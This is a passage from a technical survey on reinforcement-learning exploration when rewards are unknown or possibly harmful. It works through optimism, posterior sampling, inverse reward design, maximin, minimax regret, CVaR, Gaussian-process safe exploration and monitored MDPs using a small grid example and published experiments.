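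Arumugam and Griffiths compared posterior sampling with three other ways of building a learner from language models. In a combination-lock task, the learner had eight attempts to find the correct code among 720 and received feedback on each digit. In Wordle, it had six attempts to find a five-letter word. Posterior sampling had lower regret than the other designs in both tasks. In Wordle, the best of the other designs was not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o, even when it used a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

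Results were weaker when actions had random effects. In RiverSwim, a learner can collect a tiny reward downstream or swim against a current towards a large one. With GPT-4o, the method failed on a river of only three states. With o1-mini, it matched standard posterior sampling, but the planning errors returned on a longer river. Both models are now old, and the improvement from GPT-4o to o1-mini suggests that newer ones would do better.

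The prior caused a problem in a customer-service task. When GPT-4o wrote the list of possible faults itself, it sometimes left out the true solution, and posterior sampling cannot recover from that. Once Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the solution, their learner did far better than the others.

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents the three-model design as a template for other language agents. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a similar principle to robots. Each written prompt makes the robot's control model behave differently, so drawing a prompt at random also draws a policy at random. A vision-language model uses the results to adjust how likely each prompt is to be drawn.

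Arumugam and Griffiths assume rewards between 0 and 1, so a bad guess can at worst waste an attempt. Their results are good evidence that posterior sampling finds things quickly, but they don't show how it behaves when a visit can do harm.

### The size of the harm

Suppose that a bad cell gives −1,000,000 instead of −20, and that p, the probability that the cell is bad, is 0.01. An optimist enters on the first trip. A posterior-sampling learner enters on the first trip with probability 99%, and if it draws "bad" then, it will almost certainly enter on the second. Both accept an average loss of about 10,000 points for a gain of 6 points per trip if the cell is good. A learner that compares the expected loss with the expected gain would check the cell only if it had at least 1,684 trips to make. With ten trips, it would check only if p were below 0.006%.

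An optimist plans with the best possible reward, so the worst possible reward has no effect on what it does. Posterior sampling depends on the probability of harm but not on its size. If the learner samples the hypothesis that the cell is bad, it takes the detour whether the cell gives −5 or −1,000,000.

R-max's guarantee still holds if the learner survives making the mistake once and has enough trips afterward to recover the loss. But R-max measures rewards on a scale from 0 to Rmax, so a possible loss of a million makes Rmax at least a million. K grows with the cube of Rmax, so the number of steps in the guarantee becomes too large to be useful.

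### A corridor where optimism never learns

Both rules also assume that a learner sees a state's reward when it enters that state. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example where this assumption fails. A learner starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. It receives the reward for any coin it collects, but it can see that reward only if it has first pressed a button, which incurs a penalty. The best policy is to go straight to the large coin without pressing the button, but the learner has to press it at least once to discover this.

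To put numbers on this, suppose that either coin could be worth 1 or 10, that each step costs 1 and the button 2, and that the left coin is one step away and the right coin four. In fact the left coin is worth 1 and the right coin 10. An optimist assumes 10 for both and compares its plans:

| Plan | Value the optimist expects | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Left coin, no button | 9 | 0 |
| Left coin, with button | 7 | −2 |
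| Right coin, no button | 6 | 6 |
| Right coin, with button | 4 | 4 |

The learner goes left without pressing the button. Because it doesn't see the reward, it still believes the left coin is worth 10, and it makes the same choice on every later trip. It earns 0 points per trip when it could earn 6. The argument for R-max fails here because the learner keeps entering an unknown state without learning anything from it.

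Posterior sampling fails for a related reason. Each hypothesis it draws already specifies what both coins are worth. If that hypothesis were true, the learner would have nothing to find out, so the best plan would never include giving up points to press the button. A learner that plans using the probabilities of all the hypotheses can account for the value of what the press reveals. If it assigns equal probability to each coin being worth 1 or 10, pressing the button and collecting the left coin lowers its score by 2 points on the first trip and raises it by an average of 0.75 points on each later trip. Pressing is therefore worthwhile if the learner has at least four trips in total.

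### Exploring without regard to reward

Parisi and colleagues solve the problem by separating exploration from the learner's estimates of reward. Their algorithm counts how often the learner has tried each action in each state, treating "button on" and "button off" as different states. It selects the least-tried state-action pair as a goal and divides the logarithm of the time so far by that pair's count. If the result exceeds a threshold, the learner travels to the goal. Otherwise it follows the policy that currently looks best.

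To travel efficiently, the learner estimates how quickly it can reach each pair. It bases these estimates on its own movements, which it can always observe, so hidden rewards cannot bias them. In the corridor, it presses the button because it has rarely done so. Parisi and colleagues prove that if the learner can get from any state to any other, it tries every pair infinitely often but spends a shrinking share of its time exploring.

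They tested the algorithm in eight small worlds, with rewards either always visible or hidden in five different ways, and ran each test 100 times. It was the only method to find the best policy in the great majority of runs under all the conditions. The other methods included optimistic starting values and two kinds of exploration bonus. Pure optimism did very well when rewards were visible and actions had predictable results, but it often learned a poor policy even when rewards were hidden at random half the time. The new method's advantage was not significant in a six-state version of RiverSwim. In a single run there with a button, the new method tried every state-action pair at least 374 times, while the others never tried some of the pairs that required the button to be on.

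These results measure what the learner found out but not what it lost while exploring. Parisi and colleagues paused training at regular intervals to test the policy that looked best at that point. The learner was still exploring at the end of training. In the grid, their method would keep returning to a bad cell, though less and less often, and lose 16 points each time, whereas an optimistic learner would enter it once.

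The 2025 algorithm by Kazemipour and colleagues avoids some of these losses. It uses exploration bonuses for most unknown quantities but assumes that any reward it has never observed is the lowest possible, and it sets aside separate episodes to try to observe missing rewards. It did better than the 2024 method on 43 of 48 test tasks and about equally well on the other five. In one test, certain cells took away 10 points, but the learner could never observe the loss. The new algorithm learned to avoid these cells. The 2024 method had started with random estimates for them and kept visiting them even when it was no longer exploring.

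## Assuming the unknown state is bad until it is shown safe

In the grid, a pessimistic learner assumes the unknown cell gives −20 and takes the detour on every trip, unless evidence from elsewhere rules out the bad case.

One argument for pessimism is that a designer writes rewards only for the situations she has in mind. If she wrote nothing about a certain kind of floor, the robot can't conclude that the floor is harmless, because she would also have written nothing about a dangerous floor that never occurred to her.

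Another reason to avoid the cell is that the learner knows how much it can lose by avoiding it but may not know how much it can lose by entering. With a correct model, it can work out that the detour loses at most 6 points per trip, or 60 over ten trips. The harm from entering may have no such limit. When a bad cell gives −1,000,000, the Bayesian threshold for ten trips is only 0.006%, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unforeseen danger that precisely. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) say that a self-driving car that detects a novel object on the road should treat it as a hazard and slow down or change lanes. They are less worried about a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a new floor pattern, since a mistake there does little damage.

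### A stated reward as evidence of the intended one

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns the argument about missing rewards into an algorithm. In its main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes rewards for dirt, grass and the target, and tests them in a world that contains only those three. The robot later encounters lava. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight through, because the function doesn't penalise lava.

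Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward function that produces good behaviour, by her own standards, in the world where she tests it. The reward for a path ξ is w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts how much of each terrain the path crosses and w gives a weight to each terrain. If w* stands for the intended weights and w̃ for the stated ones, the likelihood is

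P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp( β · E[ w* · φ(ξ) ] )

The expectation is over the paths the robot would take in the training world if it followed w̃. The designer is therefore more likely to state w̃ if the resulting behaviour scores well under w*. β measures how good she is at writing rewards. At β = 0 her choice is random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best option.

Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that any candidate w is the intended reward:

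P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp( β · w · φ̃ ) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the average terrain count of the robot's training paths under w̃. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function the designer could have written, so that the likelihoods sum to 1. Computing Z exactly is impractical because each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by sampling some of the alternative reward functions or by summing over possible paths instead.

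### Why only the lava weight stays uncertain

A small example shows what the robot learns from the formula. Suppose that the training world offers two routes to the target, one across five dirt cells and one across three grass cells. The designer could have written one of two reward functions, each leading to a different route, and she wrote the one that leads to the dirt route. With β = 1, we can compare three candidates for what she intended:

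| Intended reward per cell | Dirt route | Grass route | Probability of the stated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt −1, grass −3, lava 0 | −5 | −9 | 0.98 |
| Dirt −1, grass −3, lava −20 | −5 | −9 | 0.98 |
| Dirt −1, grass −1, lava 0 | −5 | −3 | 0.12 |

The first probability is e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁹), and the others are calculated similarly. If the three candidates start out equally likely, their probabilities become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The robot has learned that the designer probably dislikes grass, but it has learned nothing about lava because the first two candidates differ only in their lava weight and are still equally likely.

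The same holds in general because no path in the training world crosses lava. The lava weight is therefore always multiplied by zero, both in the exponential and in every term of Z, so the stated reward provides no evidence about lava. If the prior treats each terrain separately, the robot remains exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

### Planning for the worst sampled reward

The robot still needs a rule for acting on this uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward would throw the uncertainty away, because it amounts to planning with the average weights. Instead, their robot draws a set of weight vectors from its posterior and chooses the path whose worst score across the set is highest:

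ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over sampled w of [ w · φ(ξ) ]

Suppose the robot can now take a shortcut across three dirt cells and one lava cell, or a detour across six dirt cells. The detour scores −6 under either lava weight. The shortcut scores −3 if lava is harmless and −23 if lava gives −20, so the robot takes the detour. It would do the same if it assigned the harmful weight a probability of only 5%, provided this weight appeared in its sample. At that probability, a robot that used the average weights would take the shortcut, because the shortcut's expected score would be −4.

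The number of samples therefore determines which dangers count as plausible. If a lava weight has a 5% probability, the robot has a 60% chance of never drawing it in ten samples and an 8% chance in fifty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a stricter version that takes the minimum separately at each step. If a path crosses two unfamiliar terrains, at most one of which is harmful, the minimum over the whole path includes one harm, while the stricter version includes two. The stricter version was much more reliable in their tests. They suggest this is because each terrain's worst case has to appear in just one of the samples, whereas the whole-path version needs a single sample that contains the worst case for every terrain.

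Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the training behaviour shows how rewards compare with each other but not where zero lies. If the designer's features give one action a score of zero under every sampled weight, the robot will choose that action unless another is better under every sample. If the reference point is the robot's starting position, the robot stays put when it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by comparing each path with the average terrain counts from training, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Our grid avoids this difficulty because the detour is known to be worth 2 points.

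### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared their robot with one that maximized the stated reward as written, and measured how often each entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, but the designer had never tested the lava weight. In a second version, the robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed during training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot could be drawn to the lava, while the robot using the new method went to the target that both sensors agreed on. In both versions, the robot using the new method entered lava less often than the literal robot.

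In the two harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator and instead received 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. In one version, the designer fitted a reward function directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells. The results were similar to those with indicators. In the other, she trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and attached rewards to the labels. All methods did worse here, partly because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target before the robot could treat it as uncertain.

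The experiments show that the robot can recognise which rewards it has no evidence about, even without a name for the new terrain. They provide little evidence about what the robot loses by being cautious, because the new terrain was always harmful and the only measure was whether the robot entered it. A robot that never left its starting cell would also have scored perfectly.

### A simulated vehicle that had never seen mud

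*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a simulated ground vehicle in a village with asphalt, grass and mud. The vehicle learned from a person's driving instead of a written reward function. The person drove almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud.

Ellis and colleagues considered 64 reward functions, giving each of the three terrains a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. For each terrain they computed the entropy of the posterior over its weight, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means complete ignorance. If the entropy reached a chosen threshold, the vehicle used the lowest possible weight, and otherwise it used the average. They tried two priors, one nearly uniform and one that encoded a preference among terrains. They compared this approach with a standard method that left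 mud at its initial weight of zero and gave grass −0.304, so it ranked mud above grass without any evidence about mud.

The table shows averages over five runs for each of three routes.

| Method | Share of time in mud, routes 1 / 2 / 3 | Path length, routes 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 31% / 17% / 90% | 327 / 267 / 465 |
| Cautious, nearly uniform prior | 21% / 0% / 0% | 336 / 436 / 455 |
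| Cautious, informed prior | 6% / 0% / 0% | 343 / 431 / 493 |

On the second route, avoiding the mud made the path more than 60% longer. On the third, the vehicle with the nearly uniform prior avoided mud and took a slightly shorter path than the standard method. Ellis and colleagues assumed that mud was dangerous, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the long detour was worthwhile.

The pessimistic part of the rule also never took effect, because the threshold was 0.99 and the highest entropy for any terrain was 0.981. The vehicle therefore used average weights throughout, and the weight for mud was negative largely because the allowed values, from −2 to 1, have an average of −0.5. With a threshold of 0.95, the nearly uniform prior would have given both mud and grass the lowest weight, −2. The results support giving unfamiliar terrain a negative starting weight, but they don't show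 whether worst-case planning works.

### Maximin on the grid

The planning rule in *Inverse Reward Design* is a form of maximin, which chooses the policy with the best worst case. In the grid, the detour earns 2N points over N trips, and checking always earns 16 points less than that in the worst case. A maximin learner therefore never checks, however many trips remain and however small p is, as long as the bad case remains possible.

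In return, the learner is certain to earn 2N and doesn't need to estimate p. The rule is also reasonable when entering the state would never reveal its reward.

### Minimax regret on the grid

Minimax regret is also a worst-case criterion, but it uses regret instead of total reward. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies it to MDPs with partly unknown rewards. The learner finds each policy's maximum regret over the reward functions that remain possible, then chooses the policy with the smallest maximum.

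In the grid, the regrets over N trips are as follows.

| Policy | Good cell | Bad cell | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid on every trip | 6N | 0 | 6N |
| Check on the first trip | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The learner should check the state when 6N is greater than 16, which means when there are three or more trips. A learner that weighs the odds makes the same choices if it sets p to 0.5, because it then gives equal weight to the possible gain of 6N and the possible loss of 16.

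A learner that may choose at random can lower its maximum regret further. If it decides once, at the start, whether to check, and checks with probability q, its expected regret is (1 − q) · 6N for a good cell and 16q for a bad one. These are equal at q = 6N / (6N + 16). For ten trips, q is 0.79 and the expected regret is 12.6, compared with a maximum of 16 for always checking.

Regan and Boutilier emphasise that minimax regret comes with a guarantee that, whatever the true reward, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than the chosen policy's maximum regret. But the rule isn't always cautious, because it ignores probabilities. With three trips and a cell that is 90% likely to be bad, the learner still checks, earning −6.6 points on average when the detour would earn 6. The rule does take the size of the harm into account. If a bad cell gave −200, the learner would check only if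 it had at least 33 trips to make.

### Conditional value at risk on the grid

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases under the prior. It equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0.

With ten trips, p = 0.3 and α = 0.5, checking earns 4 points in the 30% of cases where the cell is bad and 80 in the rest. The worst half of the cases consists of the 30% that are bad and another 20% that are good. Its average is (0.3 · 4 + 0.2 · 80) / 0.5 = 34.4, which is more than the detour's 20, so the learner checks.

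For any p below α, the same calculation gives the condition

[ p · (2N − 16) + (α − p) · 8N ] / α > 2N

Multiplying by α and collecting terms gives (α − p) · 6N > 16p, and so

p < α · 6N / (6N + 16)

This threshold is the Bayesian one multiplied by α. For ten trips and α = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.79 to 0.39. If p is at least α, the worst fraction α contains only bad cells, so the learner takes the detour.

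| Rule | 1 trip | 3 trips | 10 trips | 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh the odds | p < 0.27 | p < 0.53 | p < 0.79 | p < 0.97 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | p < 0.14 | p < 0.26 | p < 0.39 | p < 0.49 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | p < 0.03 | p < 0.05 | p < 0.08 | p < 0.10 |
| Minimax regret, no random choice | Avoid | Check | Check | Check |
| Maximin | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |

The CVaR threshold never exceeds α, even over a million trips. With α = 0.1, the learner avoids any cell whose probability p of being bad is more than 10%. This partly answers the objection that weighing the odds makes any fixed harm acceptable if the learner makes enough trips. The objection still applies when p is below α.

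### CVaR in Bayes-adaptive MDPs

In larger problems, a bad result can come from the learner's ignorance, from chance, or from both. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an automated taxi that starts each day not knowing how busy the roads are and gradually finds out. It can also be unlucky with traffic lights, whatever it knows about the roads. The direct route through the city centre is fastest on average but occasionally extremely slow, when heavy traffic and bad luck coincide.

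Rigter and colleagues cover both sources of risk by optimising the CVaR of the total reward in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, where the learner's state includes its belief. Their method uses the fact that CVaR equals the expected total reward after an adversary has changed the probabilities to make that expectation as low as possible. The adversary can multiply the probability of any complete sequence of events by at most 1/α, and the probabilities must still add up to 1.

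The grid has no random moves, so the adversary can only change the prior. It raises the probability of a bad cell from p to p/α, capped at 1. Replacing p with p/α in the Bayesian threshold gives the CVaR threshold again. A learner with α = 0.5 therefore behaves like a risk-neutral learner that thinks the cell is twice as likely to be bad, which makes risk aversion hard to distinguish from a pessimistic prior.

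When the outcomes of moves are random, the adversary has to divide its budget among them. At α = 0.25, it can multiply the probability of a sequence of outcomes by at most 4. If it doubles the probability that a road is busy, it can then at most double the probability of delays on that road. Rigter and colleagues represent this as a game in which the learner chooses an action, the adversary adjusts the probabilities of the outcomes, and the state records how much of the budget is left.

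The program solves the game approximately by simulating many possible futures and concentrating on the most promising moves for each player. The adversary has infinitely many possible adjustments, so the program starts with a few and gradually adds more, using a statistical model of the results so far to predict which new ones would hurt the learner most.

In one experiment, the learner started with 10 units of money and could bet up to 10 of them at each of six stages. It didn't know its probability of winning, which averaged 10/11 under its prior. The learner that maximised expected reward finished with 59.4 units on average, but with nothing in the worst 3% of cases. With α = 0.03, the learner hardly bet and finished with almost exactly 10 units. A first bet loses about 9% of the time, so the worst 3% of outcomes would contain only losses.

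The second experiment was a driving task with four types of road and unknown travel times. The table gives the learner's total reward over 2,000 episodes.

| Objective | Average of worst 3% | Average of worst 20% | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| CVaR, α = 0.03 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

At α = 0.03, the learner did about four times as well in the worst cases, but its average reward was about 40% lower. Another method, which adjusted the policy directly by gradient steps, scored slightly higher in the worst 3% of cases (23.9) but took over ten hours to train. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that their method also scales poorly, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task.

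Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) found an error in the theory behind the method. Rigter and colleagues had extended a 2015 result by Chow and colleagues, who solved CVaR problems step by step by tracking the adversary's remaining budget. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* gives a counterexample in which this procedure doesn't find the best policy, however finely it divides the budget. In the original problem, the learner commits to a policy and then the adversary responds. The step-by-step version reverses the order, because the learner chooses its action in each state after seeing how much of the budget the adversary has used to make that state more likely. This gives the learner an advantage, so the calculated value can be higher than any real policy achieves.

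Hau and colleagues list the 2021 paper among those whose optimality claims their result refutes. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, went further and constructed an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting value of α. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk aversion. Neither result affects the thresholds for the grid, which we derived by comparing complete totals. The experimental scores also remain valid, since Rigter and colleagues measured them from simulated episodes, but the scores don't show that the learner found the best possible policy. An older approach, which includes the reward collected so far in the state, remains correct but is harder to compute.

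### The good states that caution misses

A learner that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. Brown and colleagues call it overly conservative to avoid a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava. They add that a self-driving car that plans only for unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy highway.

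In the grid, with p = 0.01 and ten trips, a maximin learner earns 20 points, while one that checks the cell averages 79.2. Avoiding the cell saves 16 points in one case out of a hundred and loses 60 in the other ninety-nine. Maximin avoids the cell even when the designer knows that the harm isn't far greater than 16 points, though the possibility of such harm is the best argument for pessimism.

One reply is to replace the worst case with regret, which counts a missed opportunity as a loss. Regan and Boutilier argue for this because minimax regret penalises a policy under a given reward only if another policy would have done better under that same reward. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also recommends it as less conservative than worst-case planning. However, minimax regret is harder to compute. Regan and Boutilier note that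 maximin can be solved one stage at a time, but solving for minimax regret this way would let the adversary choose a different reward at every stage.

Whether a learner avoids an unknown state depends heavily on its benchmark. Brown and colleagues tested a version of regret that compares the learner with a human demonstrator instead of the best possible policy. In their gridworld, the demonstrator had walked only on white cells, and the learner didn't know how large the penalty for red cells was. At its most cautious setting, this version avoided all red cells, because any policy that enters them might do worse than the demonstrator. A version that looked only at total reward took a shortcut through one red cell even at its most cautious setting. White cells might also carry a large penalty, so a long detour across them was risky too. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation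 Learning* (2021) adds that a learner benchmarked against the demonstrator can still do better than the demonstrator by visiting states it is confident are good.

Brown and colleagues also offer a compromise, which is to maximise a weighted combination of the average and the CVaR:

λ · average + (1 − λ) · CVaR

At λ = 1 the learner weights all outcomes by their probability, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. With λ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and ten trips, the threshold for checking the unknown cell is 0.58, between 0.39 for pure CVaR and 0.79 for the Bayesian rule. In a machine maintenance test where neglect had a low average cost but was occasionally very expensive, the risk-neutral policy never replaced any parts. Lower values of λ led to more frequent replacement, and Brown and colleagues found that giving up a little average reward made the worst outcomes much less severe. The designer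 still has to choose λ and α, and a poor choice can make the learner too cautious or too willing to take risks.

The robot can also ask the designer about the unknown reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be essential. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines them with worst-case planning, so that the robot stays cautious only until it has an answer.

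## Finding out without entering the state

A learner that weighs the odds sometimes enters a bad cell, and a pessimistic learner leaves good cells unused, because both must choose a route before they know the reward. A learner that can first find out the reward from another source, such as a similar state, a sensor or a person, can take the short route when the cell is good and the detour when it is bad. It earns as much as a learner that already knew the reward, minus any reward it loses by finding out.

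### The value of an answer in the grid

Suppose the learner can find out for certain what type the cell is before its first trip. Over N trips, it then averages 8N · (1 − p) + 2N · p points. This is 6N · (1 − p) more than it would earn by always avoiding the cell, because it now profits from a good one. It is also 16p more than it would earn by checking on the first trip, because it no longer suffers the harm of a bad one. Without the answer, the learner would have picked the better of these two policies, so the answer is worth the smaller of the two gains:

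value of an answer = min of [ 6N · (1 − p), 16p ]

For ten trips at p = 0.5, the two gains are 30 and 8, so the answer is worth 8 points. With the answer, the learner averages 50 points instead of 42, so it should ask if asking loses it fewer than 8 points.

An answer has value only if it may change the learner's route. At p = 0.01, the learner would check the cell without the answer, and having it saves 16 points in one case in a hundred, so it is worth 0.16 points. At p = 0.99, the learner would avoid the cell without the answer, and having it gains 60 points in one case in a hundred, so it is worth 0.6 points. The value is highest at the threshold for checking, where the learner is indifferent between the two routes.

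The table gives the value of an answer for ten trips, first for the usual bad cell and then for one that gives −1,000,000.

| p | Bad cell gives −20 | Bad cell gives −1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 59.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 30 |
| 0.79 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 3 |

Asking is most useful when the possible harm is very large. If a bad cell gives −1,000,000 and p is 0.01, checking loses about 9,900 points on average and avoiding earns 20, while a learner with a free answer averages 79.4. Once the harm is large enough to rule out checking, the answer is worth 6N · (1 − p) regardless of the harm's size, so the learner doesn't need to know how large the harm is.

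A strict maximin learner would still not give up any reward for an answer, because its worst case is a bad cell, and there it would take the detour with or without the answer. A learner that minimises its maximum regret would ask much more readily. Giving up c for an answer leaves it with a regret of exactly c whichever type the cell is, so with three or more trips it prefers asking to checking whenever c is below 16.

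### Inferring safety from similar states

A rover that has driven safely over one patch of ground has some evidence about the patch next to it. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) uses such evidence to decide where a learner may go. The learner must stay in states whose safety value is above a threshold. It knows where its actions lead but has to learn the safety values and the rewards.

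A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the values at two states are related. A common kernel for states a distance d apart is

k(d) = exp( −d² / 2ℓ² )

The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the relationship weakens with distance. Suppose every safety value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before any measurements. If the learner measures a value y without error, its estimate for a state at distance d has mean k · y and variance 1 − k². The estimates below use y = 1 and ℓ = 2. Their intervals extend 1.41 standard deviations either side of the mean, the setting Wachi and colleagues used.

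| Distance from the measured state | Mean | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.22 to 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.61 | −0.52 to 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.14 | −1.27 to 1.54 |

If the threshold is 0, the learner can treat the neighbouring state as safe because that state's whole interval lies above 0. The states further away remain uncertain. The learner can move to the neighbour and measure again, which narrows the intervals for the states beyond it. Repeating this expands the safe region outwards from the starting state.

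The full method has stricter conditions. It assumes a limit on how steeply safety can change. If a safe state's value is at least 1 and safety can fall by at most 0.3 per cell, every state within three cells is above the threshold. The learner must also be able to reach a new state from the safe region and return from it. The method labels the remaining states unsafe if their values are almost certainly below the threshold, and uncertain otherwise.

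To decide which part of the boundary to explore, the learner solves two planning problems, one treating all uncertain states as safe and the other treating them all as unsafe. It then maximises a weighted average of the two values, but always picks its next state from the safe region, so optimism affects only the direction it explores. If the two plans have the same value, learning more about the uncertain states wouldn't help, and the learner doesn't take a detour to do so.

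Wachi and colleagues compared their method with Moldovan and Abbeel's and with the 2016 rover method, which maps the safe region without pursuing reward. They used 100 random grids and two simulations based on Martian terrain. In the Martian simulations, slopes above 25 degrees counted as unsafe, and the rover earned a point for each step in a region of scientific interest.

| Method | Random grids (1 = full knowledge) | First Mars site | Second Mars site |
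|---|---|---|---|
| Wachi and colleagues | 0.77 | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 0.74 | 29 | 45 |
| 2016 rover method | 0.70 | 5 | 0 |
| Safety known, reward unknown | 0.84 | 48 | 78 |
| Both known | 1.00 | 63 | 458 |

The new method also explored the smallest share of each map. On the random grids, its lead over Moldovan and Abbeel's method was small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 0.2. At the second Mars site, the rover lost only 11 points from not knowing which slopes were safe, but 380 from not knowing where the interesting region was.

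### When neighbours mislead

This kind of inference works only if similar states are similarly safe. Suppose the learner assumes a length scale of 2, as in the example above, but the true length scale is 0.5. The learner believes the neighbouring state has a 3% chance of being below the threshold, but the real chance is about 45%. Wachi and colleagues set the length scales for their random grids by trial and error. A learner in an unfamiliar place can't do that safely, because it would have to enter unsafe states to discover its mistake.

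Wachi and colleagues exclude hazards that are either present or absent, such as rocks and cliffs. The unknown cell in our grid is this type of hazard. If it gives either +2 or −20, safe cells on both sides are weak evidence about it. The assumption is much more reasonable for slopes, which usually steepen gradually.

### Paying to observe a reward

In active reinforcement learning, the learner chooses an action at each step and decides whether to observe the resulting reward, which incurs a fixed query cost. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) defines the objective as total reward, including any the learner didn't observe, minus the total query cost. It gives the example of a clinical trial, where the reward is a patient's outcome and measuring it takes an expensive test.

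Their queries reveal only the reward for the learner's current state and action, so the learner still has to visit the state. Their paper leaves questions about hypothetical actions to future work. A learner that can ask without visiting the state still has to decide whether an answer is worth asking for, which is usually hard to compute.

The grid case was easy because one answer settled the matter. Suppose instead that each answer is right only 75% of the time and that errors are independent. With p = 0.5 and ten trips, one answer of "bad" raises p to 0.75, which is still below the threshold of 0.79. The learner would check the cell anyway, so a single answer is worth nothing. Two answers of "bad" raise p to 0.9, and the learner gains 8.4 points on average by taking the detour instead of checking. Both answers are "bad" 31% of the time, so together they are worth about 2.6 points, but a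 learner that values answers one at a time would never ask for the first.

Krueger and colleagues warn that such greedy estimates make a learner stop asking too early. An exact calculation has to consider every sequence of answers. For K options that each give a reward of 0 or 1 at random, the number of belief states over n rounds grows as n²ᴷ. With five options and 100 rounds, this is about 10²⁰. Optimism and posterior sampling don't help, because neither gives the learner a reason to ask, as with the button in the corridor. The learner also can't score each option separately, because the value of learning about one may depend on all the others.

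Under the best policy for these repeated choices, the learner asks all its questions at the beginning, for the same reason that it should make any worthwhile check on the first trip.

Krueger and colleagues therefore propose rules of thumb. In one, the learner estimates how many queries it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best, and keeps querying while the cost of those queries is below a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. In their tests this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently across low and high query costs.

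For problems with many states, Krueger and colleagues estimate how much better the learner could plan if it knew a given reward. This estimate is correctly zero for a state that every route passes through. In a test world with a long unavoidable corridor before a fork, methods based on the estimate did better than the others. In a simple chain of states, they queried too often and did worse overall. Never querying did remarkably well in the chain when the penalty for querying was high. Krueger and colleagues describe these experiments as limited in scope.

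### Rewards that may never be visible

A learner can't always get a reward's value on request. A supervisor may go home, or a sensor may cover only part of a building. A monitored MDP represents this by adding a second process, the monitor, which either shows the learner the true reward or shows nothing. The monitor has its own states, actions and penalties. Hidden rewards still count towards the learner's total.

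Kazemipour and colleagues call a monitored MDP solvable if the learner can observe each reward under some circumstances, so a single reward that always stays hidden makes it unsolvable. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call it solvable if a single policy is best under every reward function that the learner could never rule out. The two definitions classify a problem differently when a hidden reward has no effect on the best plan. If the unknown cell could give at most −5 and its reward never became visible, the grid would be unsolvable under the first definition but solvable under the second, because the detour is best whatever the hidden reward is.

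In an unsolvable problem, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward were as low as possible. If the unknown cell's reward were permanently hidden, this policy would take the detour, as maximin does, and no exploration could show the learner that the cell was good.

### Monitored MBIE-EB

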